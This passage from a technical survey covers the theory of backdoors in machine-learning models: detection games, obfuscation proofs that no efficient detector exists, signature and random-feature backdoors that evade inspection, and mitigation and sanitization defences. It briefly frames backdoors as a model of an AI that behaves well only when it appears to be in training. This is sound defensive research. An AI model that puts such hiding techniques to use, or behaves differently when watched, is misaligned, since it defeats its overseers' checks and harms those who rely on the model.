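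This is worse than the voting detector's guarantee by a logarithmic factor, which is about 7 for dε = 0.001. Christiano and colleagues show that, for some classes, this kind of analysis cannot remove the factor.

They nevertheless consider the Boltzmann defence more promising in practice. It requires one draw instead of many rounds of learning, and a defender could approximate the draw by adding random noise to the parameters of the model she received. She can also check whether the method suits her model by measuring how far the drawn functions are from f′. If they are close to f′, they are also close to f.

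### Limits of the detection theorem

The most questionable premise is that the trigger is random, because a real attacker would usually want to choose it. The proof uses randomness when it applies the error bound d/m to x*, since this bound is an average over random inputs. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input on which the learner errs after seeing few samples. For example, let f output 1 only on s, let f* output 1 only on another string, and let s be the trigger. A learner that has never seen s predicts 0 there, which agrees with f*, so the detector accepts the backdoored function.

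The Alignment Research Center describes the random trigger as a simple stand-in for whatever distinguishes f from f* in reality, and suggests variants of the game. The attacker could choose any trigger satisfying a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, the attacker could have limited computing time, or the defender could see a record of the attacker's computation.

In another respect the game favours the attacker, because she chooses the input distribution. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a game in which the distribution is fixed and the attacker chooses the inputs, and concludes that neither definition is stricter than the other.

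The confidence is also calculated as if triggers and ordinary inputs were equally likely. A detector with confidence 0.985 may reject up to 1% of ordinary inputs, or 10,000 in every million. If only one input in a million is a trigger, nearly all the inputs it rejects could be ordinary.

The bound d/m also requires f to belong exactly to the class. (The voting argument does not require this of f*, because it relies only on samples where f* and f agree.) Results on data poisoning suggest what happens if f is only close to the class. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best achievable excess error then rises from order dη to about √(dη). For dη = 0.001, this is an increase from 0.1% to about 3%, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper's learner, much like the Boltzmann defence, draws a function with probability that falls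 exponentially with its number of errors on the sample.

The guarantee is very weak for large neural networks. For a class with a VC dimension of one billion, it beats guessing only if ε is below about 3 × 10^(−11). The Alignment Research Center replies that the detector itself uses learning, so it will outperform the bound wherever learning does. In practice, the detector's success depends on whether a learner can predict f accurately from about 1/(5ε) examples.

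The voting detector takes exponential time. For d = 100 and samples of 20,000 examples, the graph in the Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth strategy can have up to about 10^272 vertices by Sauer's lemma. The defender could instead use a majority vote among functions that fit parts of the sample, but she would still have to find those functions. She already has f′, which fits every example, but it can't help her detect a backdoor because its prediction always equals f′(x′). The learner must find a consistent function from the examples alone, which for a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key means finding a key that fits them.

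## Backdoor detection in polynomial time

A detector that checks every input while a model is in use must be fast, but the voting detector relies on a learner that takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask which concept classes a defender can protect in polynomial time. An efficient learner is always enough to protect a class, though some classes can be protected without one. For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, an attacker can use cryptography to hide a backdoor from every efficient detector.

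### Efficient defendability

A concept class is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ), a detector wins the backdoor game with probability at least 1−δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. Every function in the class must have a description of polynomial length.

The condition on ε restricts the attacker, and without it almost no class would qualify. Even a defender with unlimited time wins with probability at most 1 − (d−1)ε/2, where d is the VC dimension. For d = 101 and δ = 0.01, she can therefore win with probability at least 1 − δ only if ε is at most 0.0002.

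If the functions in a class have descriptions of polynomial length, then d is polynomial, and the voting detector would meet the definition given unlimited time. So if such a class is not efficiently defendable, the obstacle must be computation. The defender also gets no extra time when ε is smaller. The attacker may use ε = 2^(−n), and then f* and f will almost certainly agree on every one of a polynomial number of random inputs.

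### Efficient learners give efficient detectors

Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender votes as before, but replaces the slow prediction strategy with an efficient PAC learner. She sets the learner's error and failure probability to δ/12 each, so each prediction on a random input is wrong with probability at most δ/6. The learner needs a polynomial number of examples, and ε is small enough that they include an altered input with probability at most 1/5. She uses slightly more than 200 ln(1/δ) votes.

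The earlier analysis of the vote then applies with δ/6 in place of d/m. Prediction errors make the vote wrong with probability at most δ/3 on (f, x) and 2δ/3 on (f*, x*). In the second case, altered inputs add less than δ to the probability of a wrong vote. The two cases are equally likely, so she loses with probability below (δ/3 + 2δ/3 + δ)/2 = δ.

For example, for conjunctions of 100 attributes and δ = 0.01, the learner's error and failure probability must each be 1/1,200, which takes about 140,000 examples. The defender needs 922 votes, so she labels about 130 million random inputs with the function she received and runs the lion algorithm 922 times. The guarantee holds for ε up to about 1.4 × 10^(−6). With unlimited time, the bound for VC dimension 100 would allow an ε about five times larger.

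### Detection without learning

The converse is false, at least in the random oracle model, where every algorithm can query a public function RAND whose outputs are independent coin tosses. For each n-bit key K, let the class contain the function

f_K(x) = RAND(K‖x),

where K‖x is the key followed by the input.

Anyone who knows K can evaluate this function with one query. But until a learner queries RAND with the right key, the labels it sees are unrelated random bits that give no information about the label of a new input. With 128-bit keys, a billion queries test at most a billion of the 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, so no efficient learner exists. Christiano and colleagues use a counting argument instead. An algorithm that runs in time 1.5^n can write down too few predictors for any of them to match a random function on three quarters of its inputs. That count leaves out predictors that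 query RAND, but the argument about keys covers those too.

The defender, on the other hand, can accept everything. Any two functions in the class differ on about half of all inputs. For n = 20, a given pair agrees on more than three quarters of the million inputs with probability at most e^(−131,072), and there are only about 5.5 × 10^11 pairs, so under the uniform distribution the attacker has no valid f* to choose. Concentrating the distribution on fewer inputs doesn't help her, because a valid backdoor can change an input's label only if that input has probability at most ε. If such inputs make up a noticeable share of the distribution, there must be many of them, and two random functions differ on about half of them.

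This counterexample is unsatisfying because the defender wins only because the attacker has no valid attack. Christiano and colleagues fix this by allowing each function one exception. Each function in the larger class is described by a key K, an input s and a bit y. It outputs y on s and f_K(x) on every other x. Given an original function f from this class, the attacker can now insert a backdoor at any trigger x* by keeping K, setting s = x* and setting y to the opposite of f(x*). The backdoored function differs from f on at most two inputs, the trigger and f's own exception, so it is valid for ε = 2/2^n under the uniform distribution.

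To catch this attack, the defender reads s from the description and rejects if it equals the input she received. A uniformly random input equals s with probability 2^(−n). Under other distributions, f's exception might be a common input, so she also draws a modest random sample and accepts any input that appears in it, because a common input cannot be a valid trigger. A single exception barely affects a learner's error, so the class is as hard to learn as before, and this detector is faster than any learner for the class.

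Replacing the random oracle with a fixed table of random bits would leave no efficient way to evaluate the functions, because the table would need 2^(2n) entries. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that if one-way functions exist, some class that is efficient to evaluate is also efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The natural candidate replaces RAND with a pseudorandom function. However, pseudorandomness is a property of one random key, so it does not rule out two keys whose functions differ on only one input. An attacker could exploit such a pair, and a defender who accepts everything would miss the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues suspect that adapting the proof is not too hard, but nobody appears to have published a proof of the conjecture.

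### Obfuscation and punctured keys

The impossibility result for polynomial-size circuits combines two cryptographic tools. The first is an indistinguishability obfuscator, an efficient randomised algorithm that rewrites a circuit without changing its output on any input. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. For example, "x₁ and x₂" computes the same function as "not (not x₁ or not x₂)". Once the shorter circuit is padded to the size of the longer one, no efficient algorithm can tell which of the two was rewritten.

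This guarantee is not enough for the attacker, because it covers only circuits that compute the same function, and f* must differ from f on the trigger. An obfuscator could exist even in a world without cryptography. If P equalled NP, one-way functions would not exist, but one could efficiently replace any circuit with the first circuit, in some fixed order, that computes the same function. Circuits that compute the same function would then have identical obfuscations.

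The second tool is a puncturable pseudorandom function. The owner of a key K can choose an input x* and make a punctured key that computes F_K everywhere except at x*. The missing bit F_K(x*) looks random to someone who has only the punctured key.

Boneh and Waters, and two other groups, observed that one-way functions are enough to build this too. The pseudorandom function of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali already has the property. It places the key at the root of a binary tree. A pseudorandom generator stretches the string at each node to twice its length, and the two halves become the strings at the node's children. The bits of the input determine a path from the root to a leaf, and the output is a bit of the leaf's string.

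To puncture a key for three-bit inputs at 101, the owner gives out the strings at nodes 0, 11 and 100. Anyone can then compute the four leaves whose names begin with 0 from node 0, and leaves 110 and 111 from node 11. Together with 100, these are seven of the eight leaves. The string at 101 stays hidden because the two halves of the generator's output look independent, so knowing one half does not help anyone compute the other. For n-bit inputs, a punctured key consists of n strings.

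### The hybrid argument

Christiano and colleagues use these tools to attack the class of polynomial-size circuits. The attacker chooses the uniform distribution and a random key K, and lets f be an obfuscated circuit for F_K. When she learns the trigger x*, she writes a circuit that outputs the hardcoded wrong bit 1 − F_K(x*) on x* and uses the punctured key on all other inputs, then obfuscates it to get f*. Since f* differs from f only on the trigger, it is valid for ε = 2^(−n).

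A defender wins only if she can distinguish (f, x), where x is random, from (f*, x*). The proof is a hybrid argument, which turns the first pair into the second through a series of changes that no efficient algorithm can detect. It uses an intermediate function g, which the attacker could build the same way as f*, but with the correct bit F_K(x*) in place of the wrong one.

1. From (f, x) to (f, x*). Both inputs are uniformly random and independent of f, so the two pairs have the same distribution. This step needs no assumption, only the rule that the attacker chooses f before she sees the trigger.
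2. From (f, x*) to (g, x*). The circuits behind f and g compute the same function, and the attacker can pad them to the same size. By the security of the obfuscator, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritings apart.
3. From (g, x*) to (f*, x*). Only the stored bit changes. Suppose a detector noticed this. Someone with the punctured key and a bit b, which is either F_K(x*) or random, could then build the circuit with b in it, obfuscate it and run the detector. The detector's answer would help her tell F_K(x*) from a random bit. That would break the puncturable pseudorandom function, and hence contradict the existence of one-way functions. The obfuscator must run in polynomial time for this attack to be efficient.

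If a detector won with probability 1/2 + 1/q(n) for some polynomial q, it would detect the second or third change. So no efficient detector does more than negligibly better than guessing.

A defender with unlimited time would hardly ever lose the same game. For example, suppose n = 128, so that ε is about 3 × 10^(−39), and the circuits take a trillion bits to describe. Their VC dimension is then at most a trillion, and the voting detector loses with probability at most about 4 × 10^(−26).

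A defender who knows K can also win easily by computing F_K(x′) and comparing it with the output she was given. The Alignment Research Center infers that information about how a model was trained might make detection feasible despite obfuscation.

*Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI*, a LessWrong post, describes how a polynomial-time defender can make up for her limited time by questioning an AI that has unlimited computing power but may lie. She first collects n³ random examples of the clean function. Let B be the set of functions in the class that fit them all. The AI tells her the size of B and proves it through an interactive protocol in which a false claim would almost certainly fail. She then accepts an input only if the AI can prove that more than 99% of the functions in B agree with the supplied model on it. Nearly all functions in B are correct on a random trigger, so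 a backdoored output fails this test. The method works for polynomial-size circuits and a uniformly random trigger. But it needs examples labelled by the clean function, which Christiano and colleagues' defender does not have, and a new proof from the AI for every input.

### The assumptions behind obfuscation

Barak and colleagues began the study of indistinguishability obfuscation in 2001, but the first construction from well-founded assumptions came much later. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, derive it from four assumptions, each of which must hold even against attackers with subexponential running time:

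- learning with errors is hard;
- learning parity with noise is hard modulo a large prime, where only a small share of the equations are wrong but the errors can be of any size;
- local pseudorandom generators exist, as in the hardness proof for DNF formulas;
- a standard problem is hard in bilinear groups, which are algebraic structures that let anyone multiply two hidden exponents together, but only once.

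*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from LPN, DLIN and PRGs* (2022) removes learning with errors from the list of assumptions. The weak point is the assumption about bilinear groups, which a large quantum computer would break. According to *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026), nobody knows a construction from well-founded assumptions that would survive quantum attacks.

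Several obfuscation candidates might survive quantum attacks, but they rely on less familiar assumptions. *Factoring and Pairings Are Not Necessary for IO* (2022) uses only encryption based on LWE, but assumes that the encryption stays secure when it encrypts its own key and some of its randomness leaks. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) mentions others, including one that relies on a new variant of LWE. The evidence that backdoor detection is impossible is therefore stronger for defenders with ordinary computers than for those with quantum computers.

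The attack may not need obfuscation. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a private puncturable pseudorandom function, whose punctured keys also hide where the owner punctured them, might be enough. Cryptographers have built such functions from LWE.

### Checking the depth of a leaf

A defender can detect backdoors in decision trees much faster than by learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at each node and branches left or right according to its value, until it reaches a leaf labeled 0 or 1. Its size s is the number of leaves. Christiano and colleagues give a detector for trees of polynomial size under the uniform distribution. The detector runs the tree once on the given input, counts the number k of different bits the tree reads, and rejects if 2^(−k) is at most δ/s.

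A random input reaches a particular leaf of depth k with probability 2^(−k). In a tree with 1,000 leaves, it reaches some leaf of depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000 · 2^(−20), which is below 0.001. For δ = 0.001, the detector rejects exactly the inputs that reach these leaves, so it rejects fewer than one clean input in a thousand.

Now suppose the attacker must keep ε at 2^(−50). Let the trigger reach a leaf of depth k in f and a leaf of depth k* in f*. Together, the two paths read at most k + k* different bits. Every input that matches the trigger on those bits reaches the same two leaves, so f and f* disagree on it. These inputs make up at least 2^(−(k+k*)) of all inputs, and validity limits their share to 2^(−50), so k + k* must be at least 50. The trigger is random and the attacker chose f first, so with probability above 0.999 the trigger's leaf in f has depth 19 or less.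 Its leaf in f* then has depth at least 31, and the detector rejects.

The proof works for ε below δ²/s², which is about 2^(−40) in this example. It requires independent input bits. If all the bits were always equal, a random input could reach a leaf of depth 20 with probability 1/2, so depth would not indicate how rarely inputs reach a leaf. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks work for other functions that are constant on large regions, perhaps even under other distributions.

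Learning would also give an efficient detector here, but it would be slower than the depth check. Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn polynomial-size decision trees from uniformly random examples alone. An efficient algorithm can learn them with membership queries, which the defender can answer by running the tree she received. Each query in the standard algorithm is uniformly random on its own, so it rarely hits an input where the attacker changed the tree's output. But such learners generally need a number of queries at least proportional to n, whereas the depth check evaluates the tree only on the input in question.

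### Inspecting the mechanism

The depth check differs from the voting detector in the information it uses as well as in speed. The voting detector uses only the labels that f′ outputs. The depth check uses the structure of the computation that produces them, which makes it what Christiano and colleagues call a mechanistic defence. The defender also uses a mechanistic defence when she reads the exception from a function's description.

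Another reason they prefer mechanistic defences is that they study backdoors as a model of an AI system that learns to behave well only when it appears to be in training. If ordinary training produced this behaviour, training a new model on the old one's outputs could reproduce it, whereas a mechanistic defence might detect the part of the computation that becomes active only on rare inputs. In early tests on language models, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used models' internal features to flag anomalies, and how well this worked varied strongly with the model and the task.

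For Boolean formulas, an obvious mechanistic defence is to record which values enter each gate on the given input, and to reject if some gate receives a combination that is rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoor that defeats it. The original function is "xₙ and xₙ₋₁". With products for "and" and ∨ for "or", the backdoored formula for n = 4 is

((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃.

Multiplying out the brackets gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, which differs from x₄x₃ only on the input 1110. For larger n, the two functions also differ on exactly one input, in which every bit is 1 except the last.

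In the compact form, every gate receives every possible combination of inputs with probability at least 1/8, so nothing that happens at a single gate looks unusual. When the last bit is 1, each stage of the formula copies the next input bit, so its gates often carry the value 1, but when the last bit is 0, the same gates compute the conjunction of all the bits read so far. The trigger sends 1s through the whole chain while the last bit is 0. This combination is very rare, even though each gate has often received the same values on other inputs.

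Multiplying out the formula exposes the backdoor, because one gate then computes the conjunction of the first n−1 bits, and that gate outputs 1 on a random input with probability only 2^(−(n−1)). A defender might therefore try to rewrite a formula before inspecting it. The obfuscation theorem rules out an efficient method that works for all polynomial-size circuits, but it does not by itself rule out one for formulas, which are a smaller class.

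### Circuits of logarithmic depth

Polynomial-size formulas compute the same functions as polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth. Kearns and Valiant's results imply that if discrete cube roots are hard to compute, this class is hard to learn and so can't be defended by efficient learning. Christiano and colleagues ask whether the class is efficiently defendable by some other method, and the question still appears to be open.

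A detector for these circuits would provide the first natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Decision trees do not qualify because no one has proved that they are hard to learn, and the class of functions with one exception is contrived. The obfuscation theorem does not rule out such a detector, since an obfuscator may turn a shallow circuit into a deep one. If an obfuscator kept the attacker's circuits at logarithmic depth, the same three steps would show that no efficient detector exists.

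## Undetectable backdoors and their removal

A detector that runs alongside a model can examine suspicious inputs, but a buyer who must approve the model in advance has none to examine. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on its own records. But the company may keep a secret key that lets it change a few low-order digits of any application so that the classifier approves the loan, and it could sell this service to applicants.

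### Two kinds of undetectability

A backdoor of this kind consists of two algorithms. One replaces the honest training algorithm and returns a classifier and a secret key. The other uses the key to change any input x into a nearby input x′ that the classifier gives the opposite label. In Christiano and colleagues' game, by contrast, the attacker only has to change the output on one random trigger.

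The definition of undetectability uses a game. A referee tosses a coin to choose either the honest training algorithm or the backdoored one, then runs it on examples from the same distribution in either case. A detector receives the resulting classifier and must guess which algorithm produced it.

- The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no polynomial-time detector that can only query the classifier does more than negligibly better than guessing.
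- The backdoor is white-box undetectable if the same is true of detectors that receive the classifier's complete description, including every weight.

Under either definition, the backdoored classifier must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, since otherwise a detector could tell them apart by measuring accuracy.

### A backdoor made from signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, every training algorithm has a black-box undetectable backdoor. The company trains an honest classifier h and treats each input as a pair (m, z), where z is a small part such as the low-order digits. The backdoored classifier outputs whatever label the company wants if z is a valid digital signature on m, and h(m, z) otherwise. To activate the backdoor, the company replaces z with a signature on m.

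A detector that queries the new classifier gets the same answers as from h unless a query contains a valid signature. Producing such a query without the signing key would require forging a signature. Even an applicant who has bought a hundred altered applications, each with a valid signature, cannot use them to sign a new application. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor non-replicable.

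Even someone who reads the classifier's code cannot find an input on which the classifier differs from h, because the code contains only the verification key. But they can see the signature check, so this backdoor is not white-box undetectable. Obfuscation would hide the check, but honest training produces ordinary networks, and an obfuscated one would be easy to tell apart from them. In Christiano and colleagues' construction, the clean function is also an obfuscated circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a natural training algorithm can have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

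### A backdoor hidden in random weights

For a white-box undetectable backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues use a simple learner called random Fourier features. Its networks compute the sum

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ,x⟩ + bᵢ))

and output 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The honest algorithm draws Gaussian vectors gᵢ and random phases bᵢ, leaves them fixed, and fits only the weights wᵢ to the training data.

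The company runs this algorithm on the real data but tampers with the random draws. It picks a secret direction s and draws Gaussian vectors gᵢ for which γ⟨gᵢ,s⟩ is close to a whole number plus 1/2, where γ is the scale factor from continuous LWE. Adding γs to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a period. Since cos(2π(t + 1/2)) = −cos(2πt), this flips the sign of every term and therefore of the sum. The direction s can be zero in all but n^c coordinates, for any constant c > 0, so the backdoor needs to change only a small share of the input.

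The tampered vectors lie in thin parallel slabs, like the inputs in Tiegel's hardness proof for intersections of halfspaces. An efficient algorithm that could tell them from ordinary Gaussian vectors would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems. An efficient detector for the finished networks could be used to tell the vectors apart, by running the rest of the training on them and applying the detector to the resulting network. So if the lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, no efficient detector exists, even one that also sees the training data and the random draws.

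Goldwasser and colleagues construct a similar backdoor for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They assume that no efficient algorithm can find a large planted clique, a group of vertices that someone has fully connected to each other in an otherwise random graph.

The Fourier backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other to obtain γs. It also requires the company to control the randomness used in training. If the bank demanded a cryptographic proof that the company had run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, it could still receive a network with this backdoor unless it also supplied the random numbers. This remedy works only if the bank knows which training algorithm it wants, and many customers pay suppliers for that expertise.

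### Why no general test can certify robustness

Suppose an honest training algorithm returns classifiers with robust error 0 and has an undetectable backdoor whose alterations lie within the perturbation set. The backdoored classifiers then have robust error 100%, because whenever one of them labels x correctly, it mislabels the altered input x′. A certifier is an efficient algorithm that receives a finished classifier and either declares it robust or declines. It must approve honest and backdoored classifiers at nearly the same rate, since otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. If it declares 99% of the honest classifiers robust, it therefore also declares about 99% of the backdoored ones robust.

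The strength of this conclusion depends on what the certifier can access. If it can only query the classifier, the signature backdoor extends the argument to every robust training algorithm, assuming only that one-way functions exist. If it can read the weights, the argument needs a white-box undetectable backdoor. The theorem about random Fourier features provides one, but does not show that the honest networks are robust. Goldwasser and colleagues cite other work suggesting that learning with random features may have some inherent robustness.

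With obfuscation, both premises hold even for a certifier that reads the classifier's whole description. Take a robust classifier h and add a check that flips its label whenever G(z) = t, where z is a small part of the input, t is a fixed string and G is a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of z. If t is random, almost certainly no z passes the check, so the circuit still computes h and its obfuscation is indistinguishable from an obfuscation of h. If t = G(z₀), anyone who knows z₀ can flip the label of any input by setting z to z₀. No efficient algorithm can distinguish G(z₀) from a random string, so no efficient certifier can distinguish the fragile obfuscated classifier from the robust one. This argument applies to deliberately obfuscated circuits, not to the networks that ordinary training produces.

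### Why some certificates still work

Some models have efficient certificates of robustness. For a halfspace that outputs 1 when ⟨w,x⟩ ≥ t, the distance from x to the boundary is |⟨w,x⟩ − t|/‖w‖, which anyone can compute from the weights. A halfspace is too simple to contain a hidden check, so this doesn't contradict the impossibility result.

Other certification methods are always correct but often fail to certify. In a random Fourier network, moving x by a distance r changes the sum by at most 2πr · Σ|wᵢ|‖gᵢ‖, and the label cannot change if this is less than the sum's absolute value. With 10,000 coordinates, each gᵢ has length about 100 and the sum's absolute value is at most Σ|wᵢ|, so this method never certifies a radius above about 0.0016. The planted alteration has length γ, which is at least 2, and at that radius an efficient certifier that never approves a fragile network must fail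 to certify nearly all honestly trained networks.

Randomized smoothing certifies the majority vote of the supplier's classifier over noisy copies of the input, not the classifier itself. The noise corrupts the signature in an altered input, so a simple signature backdoor does not affect the vote. A supplier that knows the noise level can protect the signature with an error-correcting code and make a larger alteration. The certificate still holds because it covers only alterations below a certain size.

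### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an obvious method, training the delivered network a little further, can fail completely. With one extra layer and a constant-factor increase in size, a supplier can rebuild any network so that changing any single weight leaves its output the same on every input. All derivatives of the loss are then 0, so gradient descent never changes the network.

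Smoothing fails if the attacker wants to control the model's output on one particular input, such as a favoured person's tax return. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that the attacker can corrupt the model on the whole neighbourhood of that input. Nearly all noisy copies of the input then receive the wrong label, but inputs in this neighbourhood are so rare that the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

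Their alternative is to query the model at random points that each look like an ordinary input, and to combine the answers using a relation that the correct labels satisfy. The idea comes from research in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. For a linear function, the relation is

f(x) = f(x+z) − f(z).

Suppose inputs are lists of n numbers modulo q, and the model agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of them. To find f(x), the buyer draws z uniformly at random and subtracts the model's answer at z from its answer at x+z. Each point is uniformly random on its own, even if the attacker chose x. The model is therefore wrong at each with probability at most ε, so the difference is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε.

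For example, let f(x) = 3x₁ + 5x₂ modulo 17. The correct answer at (4, 7) is 13, but the backdoored model outputs 0. With z = (10, 2), the buyer queries (4, 7) + z = (14, 9) and gets 2, then queries z and gets 6. The difference is −4, which is 13 modulo 17.

If ε is 1%, a single difference is wrong at most 2% of the time. Taking the majority among 21 independent choices of z requires 42 queries and reduces the chance of error to less than one in ten trillion. The buyer gets the right answer without finding out whether the model had a backdoor.

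### What secure mitigation requires

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call this mitigation. Their definition requires predictions that are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. It does not require the true label at every input, which may be unknowable when labels are noisy. The assumptions concern only the inputs and their true labels, so the model can be arbitrary as long as it is accurate, which the buyer can check.

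Unlike in Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the input but does not control the distribution, and the buyer may have some correctly labelled examples.

For real-valued inputs, the buyer must choose her points more carefully. Suppose inputs are Gaussian vectors in 10,000 dimensions, x has length 100, and z is another Gaussian vector. The attacker can corrupt every point that lies more than 50 units out in the direction of x. An ordinary input lands there with probability below e^(−1250), but x+z almost always does, because it lies about 100 units out. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore prove a lemma for drawing correlated points that each follow the input distribution. They use it to construct an efficient mitigator for labels that are close to a linear function. The mitigator guarantees that a backdoor can change each prediction by at most a small tolerance.

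If the noise in the true labels is not malicious, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues get more accurate predictions by combining the answers differently. The usual method splits the answers into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. This fails when most batches contain a corrupted answer, since one extreme value can make an average badly wrong. They instead take the median of each batch and average the medians. If a tenth of the answers are corrupted and each batch has 25 answers, about 93% of the batches contain a corrupted one. But a batch's median can fall outside the range of its uncorrupted answers only if at least 13 of the 25 are corrupted, which happens less than once in a million batches.

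### Polynomials and Fourier-heavy functions

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also construct an efficient mitigator for labels close to a polynomial in several variables. Polynomials satisfy relations between points on a line. A quadratic function, for example, satisfies

f(x) = 3f(x+z) − 3f(x+2z) + f(x+3z).

The absolute values of the coefficients sum to 7, so errors of 0.01 in the answers can add up to an error of 0.07 in the result. This factor roughly doubles with each additional degree, so small errors in the model matter more for polynomials of high degree.

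The mitigators for linear functions and polynomials correct one prediction at a time, but for Fourier-heavy functions, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues produce an entire clean model. Fourier-heavy functions are functions of n bits that consist mainly of parities with large weights. They include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the bits. Query algorithms by Goldreich and Levin and by Kushilevitz and Mansour can find the large weights efficiently. With labels of 1 and −1, a backdoor on a share ε of inputs changes each weight by at most 2ε, so it cannot hide or create a parity with a large weight.

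If the correct function depends on only five bits, each weight is a multiple of 1/16, or 0.0625. A backdoor on 1% of inputs moves a weight by at most 0.02. If the buyer estimates each weight to within 0.01, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/16 therefore recovers the original weight. With all the weights restored, the new model is correct on every input.

The buyer may be unable to learn such a function by training her own model. A single parity, for example, is Fourier-heavy, but no one knows an efficient way to learn parities of many bits from random examples when 1% of the labels are wrong. If she has a model that is 99% accurate, she can find the parity by querying it.

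### Functions without structure

Mitigation depends on structure in the correct labels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that for functions without structure, a mitigator that can only query the model does no better than relearning the function from scratch. If the correct labels are independent coin tosses, for example, the model's answers at other inputs contain no information about the correct label of a given input x. A mitigator that relies on the model's answer at x repeats whatever the attacker put there, while one that ignores it needs a trustworthy labelled example of x, as a learner would.

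Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that no mitigator can be secure for every input distribution. Their linear and polynomial methods require a way to draw points that look like ordinary inputs.

### Testable sanitization

If the labels have no algebraic structure, a buyer may still be able to rely on the shape of the decision boundary. In *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry*, Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues (2026) developed the method mentioned earlier, which either rejects a supplied classifier f or replaces it with a robust classifier g that differs from f on at most a fraction α of inputs. The algorithm must accept every f in some class, such as the classifiers with small boundary volume.

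This is compatible with undetectable backdoors because the algorithm does not have to find them. Suppose an honest classifier in the class is indistinguishable from a backdoored one. The algorithm accepts the honest classifier, so it almost always accepts the backdoored one too. It must then output a robust g in both cases, which disables the backdoor for most inputs.

The guarantee holds for every input distribution, so its radius unavoidably shrinks by the factor of about √n that Lange and colleagues report. In 10,000 dimensions, a promised radius of 1 becomes about 0.01. Smoothing illustrates how such a factor can arise. In the same number of dimensions, Gaussian noise stays within distance 1 of an input only if its standard deviation is at most about 0.01, and a vote over predictions on inputs with that noise withstands only alterations of size up to about 0.02.

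Accuracy is limited as well. According to an abstract in the workshop programme of STOC (2026), a computer science conference, α cannot be arbitrarily small for the class of all classifiers with a small boundary. For this class, α depends on the size of the boundary, and this dependence is essentially optimal. If the boundary is also smooth, α can be arbitrarily small. The results also apply to halfspaces and to polynomial threshold functions, which output 1 wherever a polynomial is positive. Lange and colleagues list the paper as a manuscript in preparation, so these claims have less support than the earlier theorems.

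Sanitization protects most random inputs against small alterations, but it does not cover a specific input that the attacker chooses. For example, a backdoor that approves every tax return closely resembling one favoured person's adds almost nothing to the model's boundary volume, so the algorithm may accept the model and leave the backdoor in place. The mitigators for linear functions and polynomials would remove it, because their guarantees cover every input.

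Lange and colleagues' learner avoids the loss of radius for Gaussian inputs. The buyer labels fresh Gaussian inputs with the supplied classifier and trains a replacement on them. The replacement has boundary volume O(Kr) whether or not the supplied classifier is robust, and it keeps most of the original predictions if that classifier is close to one with boundary profile K. The replacement can still be wrong on a trigger, and the buyer has to do all the work of learning a robust classifier.

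## Whether the impossibility results apply to trained models

The attackers who defeat every efficient detector in the impossibility results write the function themselves, alter a finished network or control the random numbers used to train it. In most backdoor attacks on language models, the attacker only adds labelled examples to the training data, and the training algorithm has to learn the backdoor from them. In a preprint from October 2026, Kaneko proves that this attacker cannot install a trigger rule that is infeasible for a defender to learn from labelled examples.

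### Installing a rule means learning it

A trigger rule V gives the label 1 to triggers and 0 to all other inputs. The attacker draws m inputs from a distribution D, labels them with V and runs a training procedure on them. The resulting model should produce some fixed output on triggers and behave normally otherwise. The attacker may choose D with knowledge of V, but the training procedure, including the initial weights and random numbers, must not depend on V except through the labeled inputs. The backdoor must work on new inputs from D.

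Suppose the finished model misses a share a of the triggers and fires by mistake on a share b of the other inputs. Now define a predictor h. To label x, it runs the finished model on x and answers 1 if the backdoor fires. Training and running the model both take polynomial time, and the only information about V comes from the m labelled examples. The training procedure is therefore an efficient learner for V, and the error of h is

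a · P(V(x) = 1) + b · P(V(x) = 0),

which is at most the larger of a and b. This completes the proof.

If V is a pseudorandom function, no efficient algorithm can learn it, so no efficient poisoning attack can install it. If an attack does install V, a defender with m labelled examples from D can run the same training and obtain an equally accurate copy of V. Comparing the defender's data with the attacker's avoids relying on VC bounds, which are far too loose for networks with billions of weights.

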